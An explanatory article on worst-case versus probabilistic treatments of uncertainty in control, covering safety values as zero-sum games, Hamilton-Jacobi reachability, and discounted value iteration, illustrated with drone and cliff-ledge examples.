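# Worst-case safety and expected reward: two treatments of uncertainty in sequential decisions

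## What does it mean to treat uncertainty as an opponent or as chance?

Sequential decision-making under uncertainty is the problem of choosing actions one after another when something outside the decision-maker's control also affects what happens. For example, a pilot steers an aircraft, but the wind also affects its path. Researchers have modelled the uncontrolled part in two main ways. Some treat it as an opponent, assuming only that it stays within known limits and preparing for the worst case within them. Others treat it as chance, assigning probabilities to its possible values and looking for the behaviour that does best on average. Safety analysis often uses the worst-case model, while work on performance mostly uses the probabilistic one. Since a real machine has to be both safe and useful, some engineers now apply both models to the same machine, and even to the same source of uncertainty,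 such as wind.

### States, actions and disturbances

Take a delivery drone. Its *state*, x, is the list of quantities that suffice to predict its motion, such as position, velocity and battery charge. Many times a second the flight computer picks an *action*, u, in this case a setting of the rotors. The wind supplies a third quantity, the *disturbance* d, which is an input to the system that the controller does not choose. The next state x′ follows from these three:

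x′ = f(x, u, d)

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state, or for each history of states. Unlike a plan fixed before take-off, it lets the drone respond after wind has blown it off course.

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of methods for keeping robots safe, counts motor wear and the overall error of the model as disturbances, as well as wind. Because d covers model error, f does not have to be exactly right, as long as some permitted value of d makes up the difference. The review points out that an f and a range of d can always be found to fit any recorded history. In the extreme case, the next state simply equals d, and d can be any state at all. That model is never wrong, but it is useless for planning because it rules nothing out. How useful a model is for planning therefore depends heavily on how the designer describes d.

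### Two descriptions of the same wind

In the worst-case description, d may be any member of a bounded *disturbance set* D, for instance all winds up to 12 metres per second from any direction. This description does not specify which winds are likely or how the wind at one moment relates to the wind at the next. In the probabilistic description, d is a random draw from a distribution p, and draws at different steps are usually assumed to be independent.

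The difference between the two descriptions grows quickly with the number of steps. If a strong gust has a one in ten chance at each step and the draws are independent, the chance of ten strong gusts in a row is one in ten billion. Under the set description, that sequence counts like any other, so a policy that crashes on it does not meet the requirement.

Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, contrasted their "worst case" approach with the usual "on the average" one. To guarantee an outcome under all disturbances, they wrote, one must give "Nature" the role of "an active adversary". The controller moves, Nature picks a disturbance in full knowledge of that move, and the two continue to alternate. Treating Nature as an adversary ensures that every case is checked, and doesn't require believing that the disturbances are hostile. Bertsekas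 and Rhodes expected the approach to be useful where limits on a disturbance are easier to obtain than probabilities, or where a system must meet its tolerances with certainty. They gave chemical processes and spacecraft re-entry as examples.

The two descriptions can lead to different choices even in a single decision. Suppose the drone can fly over the rooftops or at street level, and the air will be either calm or gusty. The rooftop route is quick, but a gust there blows the drone into a mast. The chance of a gust is one in ten.

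| Route | Reward if calm | Reward if gusty | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooftops | 10 | −15 | −15 | 7.5 |
| Street level | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.9 |

The rooftops have the higher average, but the street has the higher minimum. If the chance of a gust rose above one in four, the street would have the higher average too. Its minimum is higher whether that chance is one in two or one in a million, and only a change to D could alter that. If the designer removed gusts from the list of possible winds, the rooftops would have the higher minimum, 10 to 4.

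### Expected return

A flight involves thousands of decisions, so the rewards have to add up to a single score. The standard way is to discount them. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks each reward according to how far ahead it lies, and the *expected return* of a policy is the average of the discounted sum over the random disturbances:

E[ r(x₀, u₀) + γ r(x₁, u₁) + γ² r(x₂, u₂) + … ]

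In *Discrete dynamic programming*, Blackwell values a unit of income n days in the future at the discount factor γ raised to the power n. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead counts for about 0.35, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. Without discounting, the second total would be infinite and could not be used to rank policies.

Once d is random, f and p together determine how likely each next state is, given the present state and action. The notation no longer needs the wind, and the resulting model is a *Markov decision process*. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines it in the usual way, as a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action.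 This is the standard model in reinforcement learning, where a program improves its policy by trial and error. The model does not include the set D, so a wind that a designer fears, but to which p gives no probability, has no effect on the transition probabilities.

### Failure, and states that are already lost

In an expected return, a crash is one term in a sum, so enough good deliveries can outweigh it. That is the wrong way to count for some systems, and Hsu and colleagues' examples include cars that leave the highway and prostheses that force a joint past its range of motion. For such cases, engineers define a *failure set*, the states that the system must never enter. They can conveniently describe it with a *safety margin* g, a function of the state that is negative exactly on the failure set. For a drone near a wall, g could be the distance between the drone's hull and the wall, counted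 as negative when they overlap. The system must stay out of the failure set for all future time, because a machine usually operates for longer than it can plan ahead.

A state can be outside the failure set and still be unsafe, because failure may already be unavoidable. Suppose the drone is flying straight at the wall at 10 metres per second, has no room to turn, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. In still air it needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. At 6 metres from the wall, its safety margin is still positive, but no action can prevent the crash.

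A tailwind that cancels 1 metre per second squared of the braking increases the stopping distance to 12.5 metres. So at 11 metres the drone can still stop if D contains only still air, but it cannot be guaranteed to stop if D contains that tailwind, because in the worst sequence the tailwind blows throughout. The *maximal safe set* is the set of all states from which some policy avoids failure forever, whatever disturbances in D occur. Enlarging D can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged. The set is found by solving a game between the controller and the disturbance.

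It is usually easy to find some safe set. Hsu and colleagues observe that in a static environment, a robot that is not touching anything can stay safe by never moving, but customers may return a robot that does nothing. Early self-driving prototypes on motorways similarly took the off-ramp when they could not find a safe gap in traffic. Designers want a machine that performs well while staying safe, so expected return still matters.

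### Two traditions

Abraham Wald introduced the worst-case criterion to statistics. He studied it from 1939 and by 1945 had recognised its connection with John von Neumann's theory of games. His *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) compares two criteria. A Bayes solution minimises the average risk under a known distribution over the possible states of the world, while a minimax solution minimises the largest risk. (With rewards in place of risks, the same rule is called maximin, and it makes the smallest reward as large as possible.) Wald thought minimax reasonable when no such distribution exists or the experimenter does not know it. His critics objected to treating nature as an opponent in a game. Wald himself conceded that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk, and found it only "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did.

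He also found that, under fairly weak conditions, a minimax solution is itself a Bayes solution for the distribution least favourable to the decision-maker. In the choice between rooftops and street, that distribution makes the gust certain. Statisticians of the time also worked with both criteria. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) covers both kinds of solution for problems where at each stage one can either act or pay for more information.

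Rufus Isaacs started from a problem with a real opponent, an aircraft evading a missile. His colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, were discussing how the missile should chase the aircraft, but every scheme they proposed failed against some manoeuvre. According to MacTutor's *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, the crucial idea was that they could not answer this question without also asking how the aircraft should best evade. Isaacs's first paper on the subject, *Games of Pursuit*, dates from November 1951, but Breitner recounts in *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games* that his theory stayed in internal RAND documents until 1965. In a differential game, two players act continuously on one shared state. Isaacs distinguished the game of kind, which concerns whether the evader can escape at all, from the game of degree, which typically concerns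 how long capture takes. Bernhard (2015), in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games*, defines the safe states in the game of kind as those from which the evader can guarantee escape whatever the pursuer does. Replacing the pursuer with wind and capture with failure gives something very close to the maximal safe set.

Control engineers made that substitution in the 1960s. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A minimax control problem for sampled linear systems*, took a system with a bounded disturbance and defined each control law's guaranteed performance as its highest cost over all the disturbances. The goal was to find the law that made this cost lowest. Three years later, Bertsekas and Rhodes replaced the cost with a requirement that the controller keep the state inside a prescribed "tube" through time, whatever the disturbances. *Optimal feedback solutions to the disturbance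 attenuation regulator* (Rawlings and Mannini, 2025) traces a Soviet line of research to Bulgakov's work of the 1940s and credits Gadzhiev's research with influencing Dorato and Drenick in the West.

The probabilistic tradition also has roots at RAND. Richard Bellman came there in the summer of 1949, and a colleague suggested that he work on multistage decision processes, as he recalls in the autobiography from which Stuart Dreyfus published extracts. Bellman called the subject dynamic programming. In *A Markovian decision process*, Bellman (1957) analysed a recurrence that arose in a problem about replacing industrial equipment. Ronald Howard was writing a thesis on such processes that same year, and Howard (2002) says that he did not know of Bellman's ideas on improving a policy step by step. Blackwell credits Howard's 1960 book with solving the discounted problem. According to Bertsekas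 and Rhodes, who set out an alternative, the most common approach in engineering was to model noise as a random process and minimise the expected squared deviation from a target path.

Both theories can work backwards from later decisions to earlier ones because, whatever state a decision-maker has reached, the rest of an optimal course must be optimal from there. This is Bellman's principle of optimality, and Isaacs called his own version the "tenet of transition". At each step, the worst-case theory takes the worst value over the disturbances in D, while the expected-reward theory takes the average under p.

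### The mixed problem

If the average is the right measure of performance and the worst case is the right test of safety, a designer can write both into one problem:

maximise E[ r(x₀, u₀) + γ r(x₁, u₁) + γ² r(x₂, u₂) + … ], with each d drawn from p,

subject to: xₜ is outside the failure set at every time t, for every sequence d₀, d₁, d₂, … in D.

Hsu and colleagues state that the objective and the safety condition may describe uncertainty differently. Their example pairs an expected cost with a constraint that holds for all d in D.

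A third route for the drone, over the river, shows how the mixed problem works. It earns 8 in calm air. A gust there delays the drone and drains its battery, for a reward of −2, but there is nothing to hit. The average is 7.0. Maximising the average still selects the rooftops, at 7.5, and maximising the minimum reward still selects the street, at 3. The mixed problem uses the worst case only to exclude routes that can end in the failure set. This rules out the rooftops, where a gust leads to failure, and the river has the better average of the two routes that remain.

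A large enough penalty for crashing can also rule out the rooftops through the average alone, but unlike the constraint, its effect depends on the chance of a gust. If that chance is one in ten, a reward of −1,000 for hitting the mast is enough. But for any finite penalty, the rooftops have the higher average again if the chance is small enough, because their average then approaches 10 and the river's is only 8.

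Wald had already remarked that a separate bound on some errors may be desirable when the possible errors are of completely different kinds, as when one may lead to deaths and the others only to financial loss. His bound limited the probability of those errors but did not rule them out. Oh and colleagues go further, with a formal constraint that requires the system to avoid failure with probability one, though this is not literally the same as avoiding it for every sequence in D. They describe the conventional view as treating probabilistic and worst-case uncertainty as mutually exclusive, and argue that combining them is sound and gives the best expected performance available under strict safety.

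The difference between the two requirements depends on how p and D relate, and the mixed problem does not require them to match. A designer may include winds in D that have zero probability under p, to leave some room for error. The opposite mismatch is more dangerous, because if p gives positive probability to winds stronger than any in D, the drone can satisfy the constraint and still crash.

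## How is a safety value defined as a game?

Control engineers compute a number for each state x, the *safety value* V(x), because they can't check directly whether a state belongs to the maximal safe set. That would mean trying every policy against every endless sequence of disturbances. The safety value comes from a game between the controller and an imaginary opponent who picks the disturbances from D. The controller tries to maximize the lowest safety margin of the whole run, and the opponent tries to minimize it, so the game is *zero-sum*. V(x) is the lowest margin in a run starting from x when both play as well as they can. The maximal safe set consists of the states with a value of zero or more.

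### Scoring a run by its worst moment

Suppose a drone has passed through the states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. The payoff of that run is

the lowest of g(x₀), g(x₁), g(x₂), …

Since g is negative exactly on the failure set, the payoff is negative if the drone ever failed and zero or positive otherwise. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017), Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues used the continuous-time version of this payoff to keep a small quadrotor from hitting the ground while it learned to fly.

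Safety is measured by the smallest margin during the flight because a sum of margins can rank a drone that crashed above one that didn't. If one drone has margins of 5, 5, −1 and 5 metres at four successive steps, where the negative margin means a crash, and another has a margin of 1 metre at each step, the sums are 14 and 4, so the crashed drone scores higher. The minimums are −1 and 1, and larger margins later in the flight cannot raise the −1.

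An endless run may have no lowest margin, as when the margins are 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The payoff is then the infimum, the largest number that none of the margins falls below, which here is 0. This drone gets ever closer to failure without failing, so a payoff of exactly zero has to count as safe. A negative infimum means that at least one margin was negative.

A simpler payoff, 0 for a run without failure and −1 for any other, would give the same safe set but wouldn't show how close each run came to failure. Isaacs faced the same choice in pursuit problems. Hsu and colleagues explain that he turned a game of kind, in which the pursuer either catches the evader or doesn't, into a game of degree, in which the players compete over the closest distance between them. If that distance falls below the capture radius, the pursuer also wins the original game, and the best strategies for the distance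 game are also best for capture. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a 2017 tutorial by Bansal, Chen and colleagues, calls this the level set approach.

The designer has some freedom in choosing g. Measuring the margin in feet instead of metres multiplies every safety value by the same positive number, so their signs don't change. More generally, any two margins that are negative on the same failure set give the same maximal safe set, though they may rank the states inside it differently.

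### From a whole run to a single step

The controller and the opponent take turns forever, and the opponent sees each action before picking a disturbance. Starting from x₀ = x, the value is

V(x) = max over u₀, min over d₀, max over u₁, min over d₁, … of the lowest of g(x₀), g(x₁), g(x₂), …

No computer can work through an infinite string of choices, but the string has a repeating structure. The lowest margin of the whole run is either the margin now, g(x), or the lowest margin from the next step onwards, whichever is smaller. Neither player can still change g(x), so it can come out in front of all the choices. Once the players have picked u and d, they face the same game again from the state f(x, u, d), and by the principle of optimality that game is worth V(f(x, u, d)). This gives

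V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

The value of a state is the smaller of its present margin and the best next value that the controller can guarantee. The matching equation for expected return instead adds the present reward to the discounted future value.

V appears on both sides of the equation, so Hsu and colleagues solve it iteratively, starting with V equal to g and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. After n sweeps, the value at each state is the margin that the controller can guarantee throughout the next n steps. A longer game gives the opponent more chances to reduce the margin, so the values never rise from one sweep to the next. According to Hsu and colleagues, they typically stop changing after finitely many sweeps.

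### A robot on a ledge

In a small example, a robot stands on a ledge with positions 1 to 5, and position 0 is the bottom of the cliff. At each step it can move by −1, 0 or +1, with +1 leading away from the cliff. A gust may then push it towards the cliff. The push is 0 or 1 at positions 3, 4 and 5, and 0 or 2 at positions 1 and 2, which are more exposed. The next position is the present one plus the action minus the push, with results below 0 set to 0 and those above 5 set to 5. The safety margin is g(x) = x − 0.5, so only position 0 is a failure.

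In the first sweep, the robot's best move at position 1 is +1, but a push of 2 then sends it to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the value of position 1 drops from 0.5 to −0.5. At position 2, moving by +1 against a push of 2 leaves the robot at 1, where the margin is 0.5, and either of the other actions could send it over the cliff immediately. The value of position 2 therefore drops from 1.5 to 0.5. At position 3, moving by +1 against the strongest push leaves the robot where it was, so the value of position 3 stays at 2.5.

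The second sweep uses the new value of position 1, which is −0.5. The robot cannot prevent a gust from moving it from position 2 to position 1, so the value of position 2 also drops to −0.5. A third sweep changes no values.

| Position | g | After sweep 1 | After sweep 2 | Safe actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | none |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | none |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | none |
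| 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | +1 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0, +1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | −1, 0, +1 |

The maximal safe set is {3, 4, 5}. Position 2 is outside it even though it has a positive margin and the robot could walk from there to position 3 in still air. D allows two strong gusts in a row, which would take the robot from 2 to 1 and then to 0.

The recursion also explains why, in general, the controller can avoid failure forever exactly when V(x) is zero or more. If V(x) is zero or more, then g(x) is too, and the controller has an action that keeps V at zero or more for every disturbance. It can avoid failure forever by choosing such an action at each step. Conversely, a policy that avoids failure against every sequence of disturbances guarantees a lowest margin of at least zero, so V(x) cannot be negative. The same reasoning works for thresholds above zero, as Fisac and colleagues prove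 in their quadrotor paper. On the ledge, positions 4 and 5 have a value of at least 3, and a robot that starts in either can stay within those two forever by always choosing +1.

An action is safe if every permitted disturbance leaves the system inside the maximal safe set. At position 4, standing still leads to 4 or 3, both of which are safe, but moving by −1 could lead to 2, which is not. At position 3, even standing still is unsafe, because a push of 1 would take the robot to 2. At position 5, every action is safe.

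Hsu and colleagues define the optimal safety policy as the action that maximises the worst next value:

π*(x) = the u that maximises min over d of V(f(x, u, d))

At positions 3, 4 and 5 this is always +1, so the robot retreats to the far end of the ledge and stays there. That is seldom the most useful behaviour, and a robot with work to do could choose another safe action. At positions 1 and 2 all three actions have the same worst case, −0.5, so the formula does not distinguish between them. An engineer would still program +1 there, since the worst gust may not come.

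The same calculation also gives the worst disturbance. On this ledge the value never rises as the robot gets closer to the cliff, so the strongest push is always among the worst. At position 5 that push makes no difference against +1, because the robot ends at 5 either way.

### Why the calculation starts from the margin

The recursion has more than one solution. For example, if V equals the lowest margin on the ledge, −0.5, at every position, then the best guaranteed next value is also −0.5 everywhere. Since g(x) is never below −0.5, the right-hand side equals −0.5 and the equation holds. The whole ledge is unsafe under this V, but positions 3 to 5 count as unsafe only because their neighbours do, not because they lead to an actual fall.

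There are other false solutions in between. Capping the true values at any number c also satisfies the equation, because capping before or after a max or min gives the same result. With c = 3, the signs are still right, but positions 4 and 5 both get the value 3 and can no longer be told apart. With c = −0.5, capping gives the constant solution.

Starting the calculation from V = g avoids the wrong solutions. Every solution is at or below g, because the right-hand side is a minimum that includes g. Raising V at some state cannot lower the right-hand side anywhere, so values that start at or above every solution stay there after each sweep. The values decrease to the largest solution, which is the true safety value. Starting from −0.5 everywhere would make the calculation stop immediately with the wrong answer.

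The same pattern holds in games that include chance, where the aim is to maximise the probability of staying safe. In *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games* (2026), this maximum probability is the greatest fixed point of the update, meaning the largest function that the update leaves unchanged, while the maximum probability of reaching a target is the least fixed point. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) proves that, when both players move at once, repeating the update from the highest possible values converges to the greatest fixed point. Discounting removes the ambiguity about which fixed point is meant, since the discounted safety equation in *λ-Reachability* (2026) has only one solution.

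### Who moves first?

In the recursion, the opponent picks d after seeing u. The order can decide whether a state is safe. Suppose a drone is one step away from a pole that stands straight ahead. It can steer one metre to the left or to the right, and the wind will also push it one metre to the left or to the right. If the two movements agree, the drone passes 2 metres from the centre of the pole. If they cancel, it hits the pole. With the margin set at the distance from the centre minus 1 metre, the results are:

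| | Wind to the left | Wind to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Steer left | 1 | −1 |
| Steer right | −1 | 1 |

Game theorists call this pattern matching pennies. If the controller commits first, the opponent can always choose the opposite direction, so max over u of min over d is −1. If the controller knows the wind first, it can steer the same way, so min over d of max over u is 1. Max-min is never greater than min-max because the second mover can respond to the first.

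The controller could also toss a coin to decide which way to steer. If the wind does not depend on the toss, the drone misses the pole half the time. This does not guarantee safety, because for either result some permitted wind causes a crash.

Max-min is the appropriate order for a safety guarantee because the flight computer has to set the rotors before it knows what the air will do during the next step. The definition of the maximal safe set also requires this order, since one policy has to work for every sequence in D. On the ledge, the order doesn't affect the values, because +1 is the best reply to every gust. It does affect which actions are safe, since a robot at position 3 that knew no gust was coming could safely stand still.

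The player who moves first can still choose each move after seeing the results of earlier ones. Suppose a drone flies along a corridor with walls at −2 and 2, so its sideways position can be −1, 0 or 1, and it starts at 0. At each step it can shift by −1, 0 or 1, and the wind then shifts it by −1 or 1. A drone that always steers back to the middle ends each step at −1 or 1 and never touches a wall. But no plan fixed before take-off is safe for even two steps. If the planned shifts add up to zero or more, two gusts of 1 take the drone to 2 or beyond, and if they add up to less than zero, two gusts of −1 take it past −2.

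### The game in continuous time

Real wind and rotors act continuously, not in turns, so it is less clear what "seeing the other's move" means. In *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) compared four possibilities. Open-loop play, in which both sides fix their entire input in advance, is unsuitable for checking a controller that reacts to the state. Under state feedback, each side chooses its current input from the current state. Under *non-anticipative* play, the opponent also knows the controller's input up to and including the present moment. Under anticipative play, the opponent knows the controller's future inputs as well, an advantage no real disturbance has.

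State feedback is closest to how real controllers work, but Bernhard points out that the best feedback rules are often discontinuous, and with a discontinuous rule the equations of motion may have no solution, or several. Mitchell and colleagues therefore used non-anticipative strategies for the opponent. Such a strategy, β, turns the controller's whole input signal into a disturbance signal. If two control signals agree up to time s, the disturbances β produces must also agree up to time s, so the opponent can respond to the present and the past but not to the future. Bernhard credits Elliott, Kalton, Roxin and Varaiya with the idea.

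The value is then

V(x) = inf over β of sup over u(·) of the lowest margin along the run

where inf and sup are the versions of min and max for infinitely many options. The order seems to have reversed, since the opponent now comes first in the formula. But β is a complete set of replies, one for each thing the controller might do, and the actual disturbance still depends on the control. In the pole example, the opponent's best β is "push the opposite way", and the value is −1, as it was for max-min.

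Mitchell and colleagues gave the opponent this advantage because they preferred to overestimate the unsafe states. The value under non-anticipative play is never higher than the value under state feedback, so a state that passes the stricter test also passes the other. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors*, note that an opponent who reacts to the current input may push the state slightly outside a closed safe set. They require only that, over any finite time, the controller can keep the state as close to the set as one likes.

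#### When the order stops mattering

A game has an upper and a lower value, depending on which side may respond to the other. Fisac, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints*, define both, and say that the game "has value" when they are equal. A standard condition for this is *Isaacs's condition*. For every state x and every vector p,

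max over u of min over d of p·f(x, u, d) = min over d of max over u of p·f(x, u, d)

Here f is the rate at which the state changes, and p·f is the speed of that change in the direction p, multiplied by the length of p. The condition holds whenever f is the sum of a part that depends on x and u and a part that depends on x and d. The controller can then maximise its part of p·f while the opponent minimises its own, and neither gains from seeing the other's choice. Bernhard notes that pursuit games satisfy the condition because each vehicle's motion depends only on its own controls. According to the CMU Intent Lab, state feedback is enough when the dynamics separate in this way. When they don't, the opponent's extra information makes the computed unsafe set slightly larger.

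The drone near the pole also has additive dynamics, but the order of moves mattered there because the steps were large. Suppose that in the same final second the drone and the wind each make a hundred moves of 1 centimetre instead of one move of a metre. A controller that always moves second can now get 2 centimetres from the centre line, but the wind can stop it from getting any further. A controller that moves first stays on the line. The drone hits the pole in both cases, and the advantage of moving second shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter.

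The advantage of responding last does not shrink if the inputs multiply. Suppose a fault can reverse the drone's steering, so that the sideways speed is u × d, where u and d are each −1 or 1. Whoever responds last controls the direction, however short the steps are. Isaacs's condition fails because, for p = 1, its left-hand side is −1 and its right-hand side is 1.

#### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs inequality

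The continuous-time version of the recursion follows from a very short time step. In the discrete recursion, subtracting V(x) from both sides leaves

0 = min{ g(x) − V(x), max over u of min over d of [V(f(x, u, d)) − V(x)] }

The expression in square brackets is the change in value over one step. For a run that ends at time T, dividing this change by the length of the step and letting the step shrink gives the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality*, which Fisac and colleagues use for their quadrotor:

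0 = min{ g(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d of ∇V·f(x, u, d) }, with V(x, T) = g(x)

At the final time T, the value is just the current margin, so V(x, T) = g(x). The gradient ∇V gives how fast V changes with each state variable, such as position or speed. Its dot product with f is the rate at which the value changes because the system moves, and ∂V/∂t adds the change from having less time left. The controller maximizes the sum of these two terms, and the opponent minimizes it.

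The outer minimum means that neither expression may be negative and at least one must be zero. Because g(x) − V(x, t) cannot be negative, the value never exceeds the present margin. If the value is strictly below the present margin, the worst moment is still to come, so the rate of change must be zero because the future minimum stays the same as the run proceeds under best play on both sides. If the two are equal, the present may be the worst moment of the run, and the margin can then improve.

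The braking drone from earlier provides a check on the inequality. In the worst tailwind it can slow down by only 4 metres per second squared, so it needs v²/8 metres to stop from a speed v. At a distance s from the wall, this suggests the value V = s − v²/8. At 10 metres per second, V is 2.5 at a distance of 15 metres and −1.5 at 11 metres. V changes by 1 for each metre of distance and by −v/4 for each unit of speed. Under full braking and the worst tailwind, the distance changes at the rate −v and the speed at the rate −4, so V changes at the rate −v + (−v/4)(−4) = 0. Since V is constant in time and g − V = v²/8 is positive, the inequality holds. If the drone brakes less hard, the value falls, and if the tailwind is weaker than the worst case, the value rises.

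Mitchell and colleagues proved their result for an equivalent equation:

∂V/∂t + min{ 0, max over u of min over d of ∇V·f(x, u, d) } = 0, with V(x, T) = g(x)

Leung (2024), in the lecture slides *Decision-Making & Control for Safe Interactive Autonomy*, explains the minimum with zero as "Take the minimum value along the trajectory". Without this minimum, the equation would describe a game scored only on the final margin, and a drone that had flown through an obstacle would count as safe. In their proof, Mitchell and colleagues gave the opponent an additional input between 0 and 1 that multiplies the speed of the whole system. The opponent can set this input to 0 as soon as the system enters the failure set, which keeps it there until the end of the run. Choosing between freezing the motion and letting it continue is equivalent to taking the smaller of 0 and the ordinary rate of change.

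V can have kinks where no gradient exists, so mathematicians use a generalised kind of solution, the *viscosity solution*. For a run of fixed length, it is unique under fairly mild conditions, but uniqueness is not assured for endless runs. Choi and colleagues warn that without discounting, the value can be discontinuous and the equation can have several solutions, like the recursion on the ledge.

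### An opponent who need not exist

The opponent is only a device for proving that the system avoids failure for every sequence of disturbances in D. If a policy is fixed and has no randomness, any failure caused by an opponent who watches every state and action can also be caused by a sequence of disturbances that occurs by accident. When the same disturbances arrive in the same order from the same starting state, the policy meets the same states and takes the same actions, so the system fails in the same way. For example, a robot that always stands still at position 3 of the ledge falls if the first push is 1 and the next is 2, whether or not anyone intended it. Bernhard gives a general version of this result for differential games, a lemma due to Berkovitz. Against a fixed strategy, the opponent gains nothing by using feedback instead of a signal chosen in advance.

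Bansal and colleagues likewise explain that the disturbance does not react to the controller, but one of the possible disturbances happens to be the worst for the chosen control. Fisac and colleagues add that a controller that is safe against the best opponent is also safe against all weaker ones. In their quadrotor work, the disturbance represents the model's error, which they treat as a fixed but unknown function of the state rather than as random.

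Still, the device can be too pessimistic, because the opponent may use any sequence in D, including physically impossible ones. Mitchell and colleagues mention uncertain parameters as an example. If a drone carries a package that weighs between 1 and 2 kilograms, the weight stays the same throughout the flight, but the opponent can change it at every instant. A policy that fails only against such changes is not dangerous in reality, yet the analysis rejects it. This extra caution comes from how the designer described the disturbance. Describing the weight as an unknown constant would avoid it but make the state more complicated.

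In practice, the worst-case assumption can lead to few false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues applied the method to air traffic, where two aircraft must stay five nautical miles apart. For each pair they solved two games, treating each aircraft in turn as the pursuer, although neither pilot wanted a collision. They ran about 1,600 examples with data from the control centre for northern California and Nevada. The method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

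## How is the safety value computed for large systems?

The ledge has only six positions, so a computer can list the value of each. The position and speed of a real drone vary continuously, so engineers have to approximate V. They either store it at the points of a grid or train a neural network to estimate it. A grid gives accurate values but works only for systems with few state variables. A network can handle dozens of variables, but a positive estimate no longer proves that a state is safe.

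### Solving the game on a grid

The designer sets up a grid by choosing a range and a spacing for each state variable. The computer then runs the same sweeps as on the ledge, trying every combination of action and disturbance at every grid point. The next state usually lies between grid points, so the computer interpolates V from the neighbouring points.

With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 values. Six variables need a trillion, or about 4 terabytes at four bytes each, and a seventh multiplies that by 100. A drone has twelve variables, counting its three coordinates, three angles and the rate at which each changes. Oh and colleagues put the limit of the method at six continuous state dimensions. *Conservative Linear Envelopes for Nonlinear, High-Dimensional, Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Sharpless, Chow and Herbert, 2024) gives the same figure but notes some exceptions,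 such as systems that split into smaller parts. Two independent subsystems of three variables each need only two grids of a million points.

Sharpless and colleagues avoid the grid in another way. For linear systems, the Hopf formula gives the value at one state without computing it at all the others, and researchers have used it on systems with up to 4,096 dimensions. Most machines are not linear, so Sharpless and colleagues bound the error of a linear model and treat that error as an extra disturbance that the opponent controls. A controller that wins against this stronger opponent also wins in the real system. They applied the method to a 15-dimensional pursuit game between five cars. The resulting set is guaranteed to be safe, but it can be smaller than the maximal safe set.

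### Why learning needs a discount

A neural network stores V as a formula with adjustable weights, so the network's size does not have to grow exponentially with the number of variables. In *temporal-difference learning*, a program observes the system one step at a time and, after each step, moves its estimate for the current state towards the right-hand side of the recursion. The program needs only a simulator or a set of recordings, not a formula for f. For example, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimated a safety value from recordings of a real car in extreme manoeuvres. Such recordings contain only the disturbances that happened to occur.

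The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this kind of learning is sure to converge to the right function if the recursion is a *contraction*, meaning that applying it to any two candidate functions multiplies the largest gap between them by at most a fixed factor below 1. Repeated updates then lead to the same solution from any starting point.

The undiscounted safety recursion is not a contraction, because it has several solutions. On the ledge, the true value and the false solution of −0.5 everywhere differ by 5 at position 5, and the gap stays at 5 because an update changes neither of them. Starting from V = g prevents a grid solver from reaching a false solution, but it does not guarantee this for a network, because adjusting the weights for one state also changes the estimates for others. If such a change pushes the estimates too low, further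 updates may never raise them.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues solved this problem in 2019 with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. *λ-Reachability* gives their recursion for a fixed policy. For the game between controller and disturbance, it reads

V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

One can think of γ as the probability that the run continues after the current step. Taking a maximum or a minimum never widens the gap between two functions, and γ multiplies the only term that contains V, so each update multiplies the gap by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 updates reduce any initial error to less than 1% of its size.

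### What the discount does to the ledge

The solution of the discounted recursion is not the true safety value. At position 0 the value is still −0.5. At position 1 the worst gust sends the robot to 0 whatever it does, so

V(1) = (1 − γ) × 0.5 + γ × (−0.5) = 0.5 − γ

At position 2 the best action is +1, and the worst gust then takes the robot to position 1:

V(2) = (1 − γ) × 1.5 + γ × (0.5 − γ) = 1.5 − γ − γ²

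This is positive whenever γ is below about 0.823, although position 2 is unsafe. The values of positions 3, 4 and 5 do not change.

| γ | V(1) | V(2) | Positions labelled safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 1 to 5 |
| 0.8 | −0.30 | 0.06 | 2 to 5 |
| 0.9 | −0.40 | −0.21 | 3 to 5 |
| 0.99 | −0.49 | −0.47 | 3 to 5 |

With γ = 0.8, standing still would count as safe for a robot at position 3, because the worst gust takes it only to position 2. Two strong gusts could then throw it off the cliff.

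Discounting can overestimate the true safety value but never underestimate it, because it mixes in the present margin g(x), which is never below the true value. It can therefore make an unsafe state look safe, but not the reverse.

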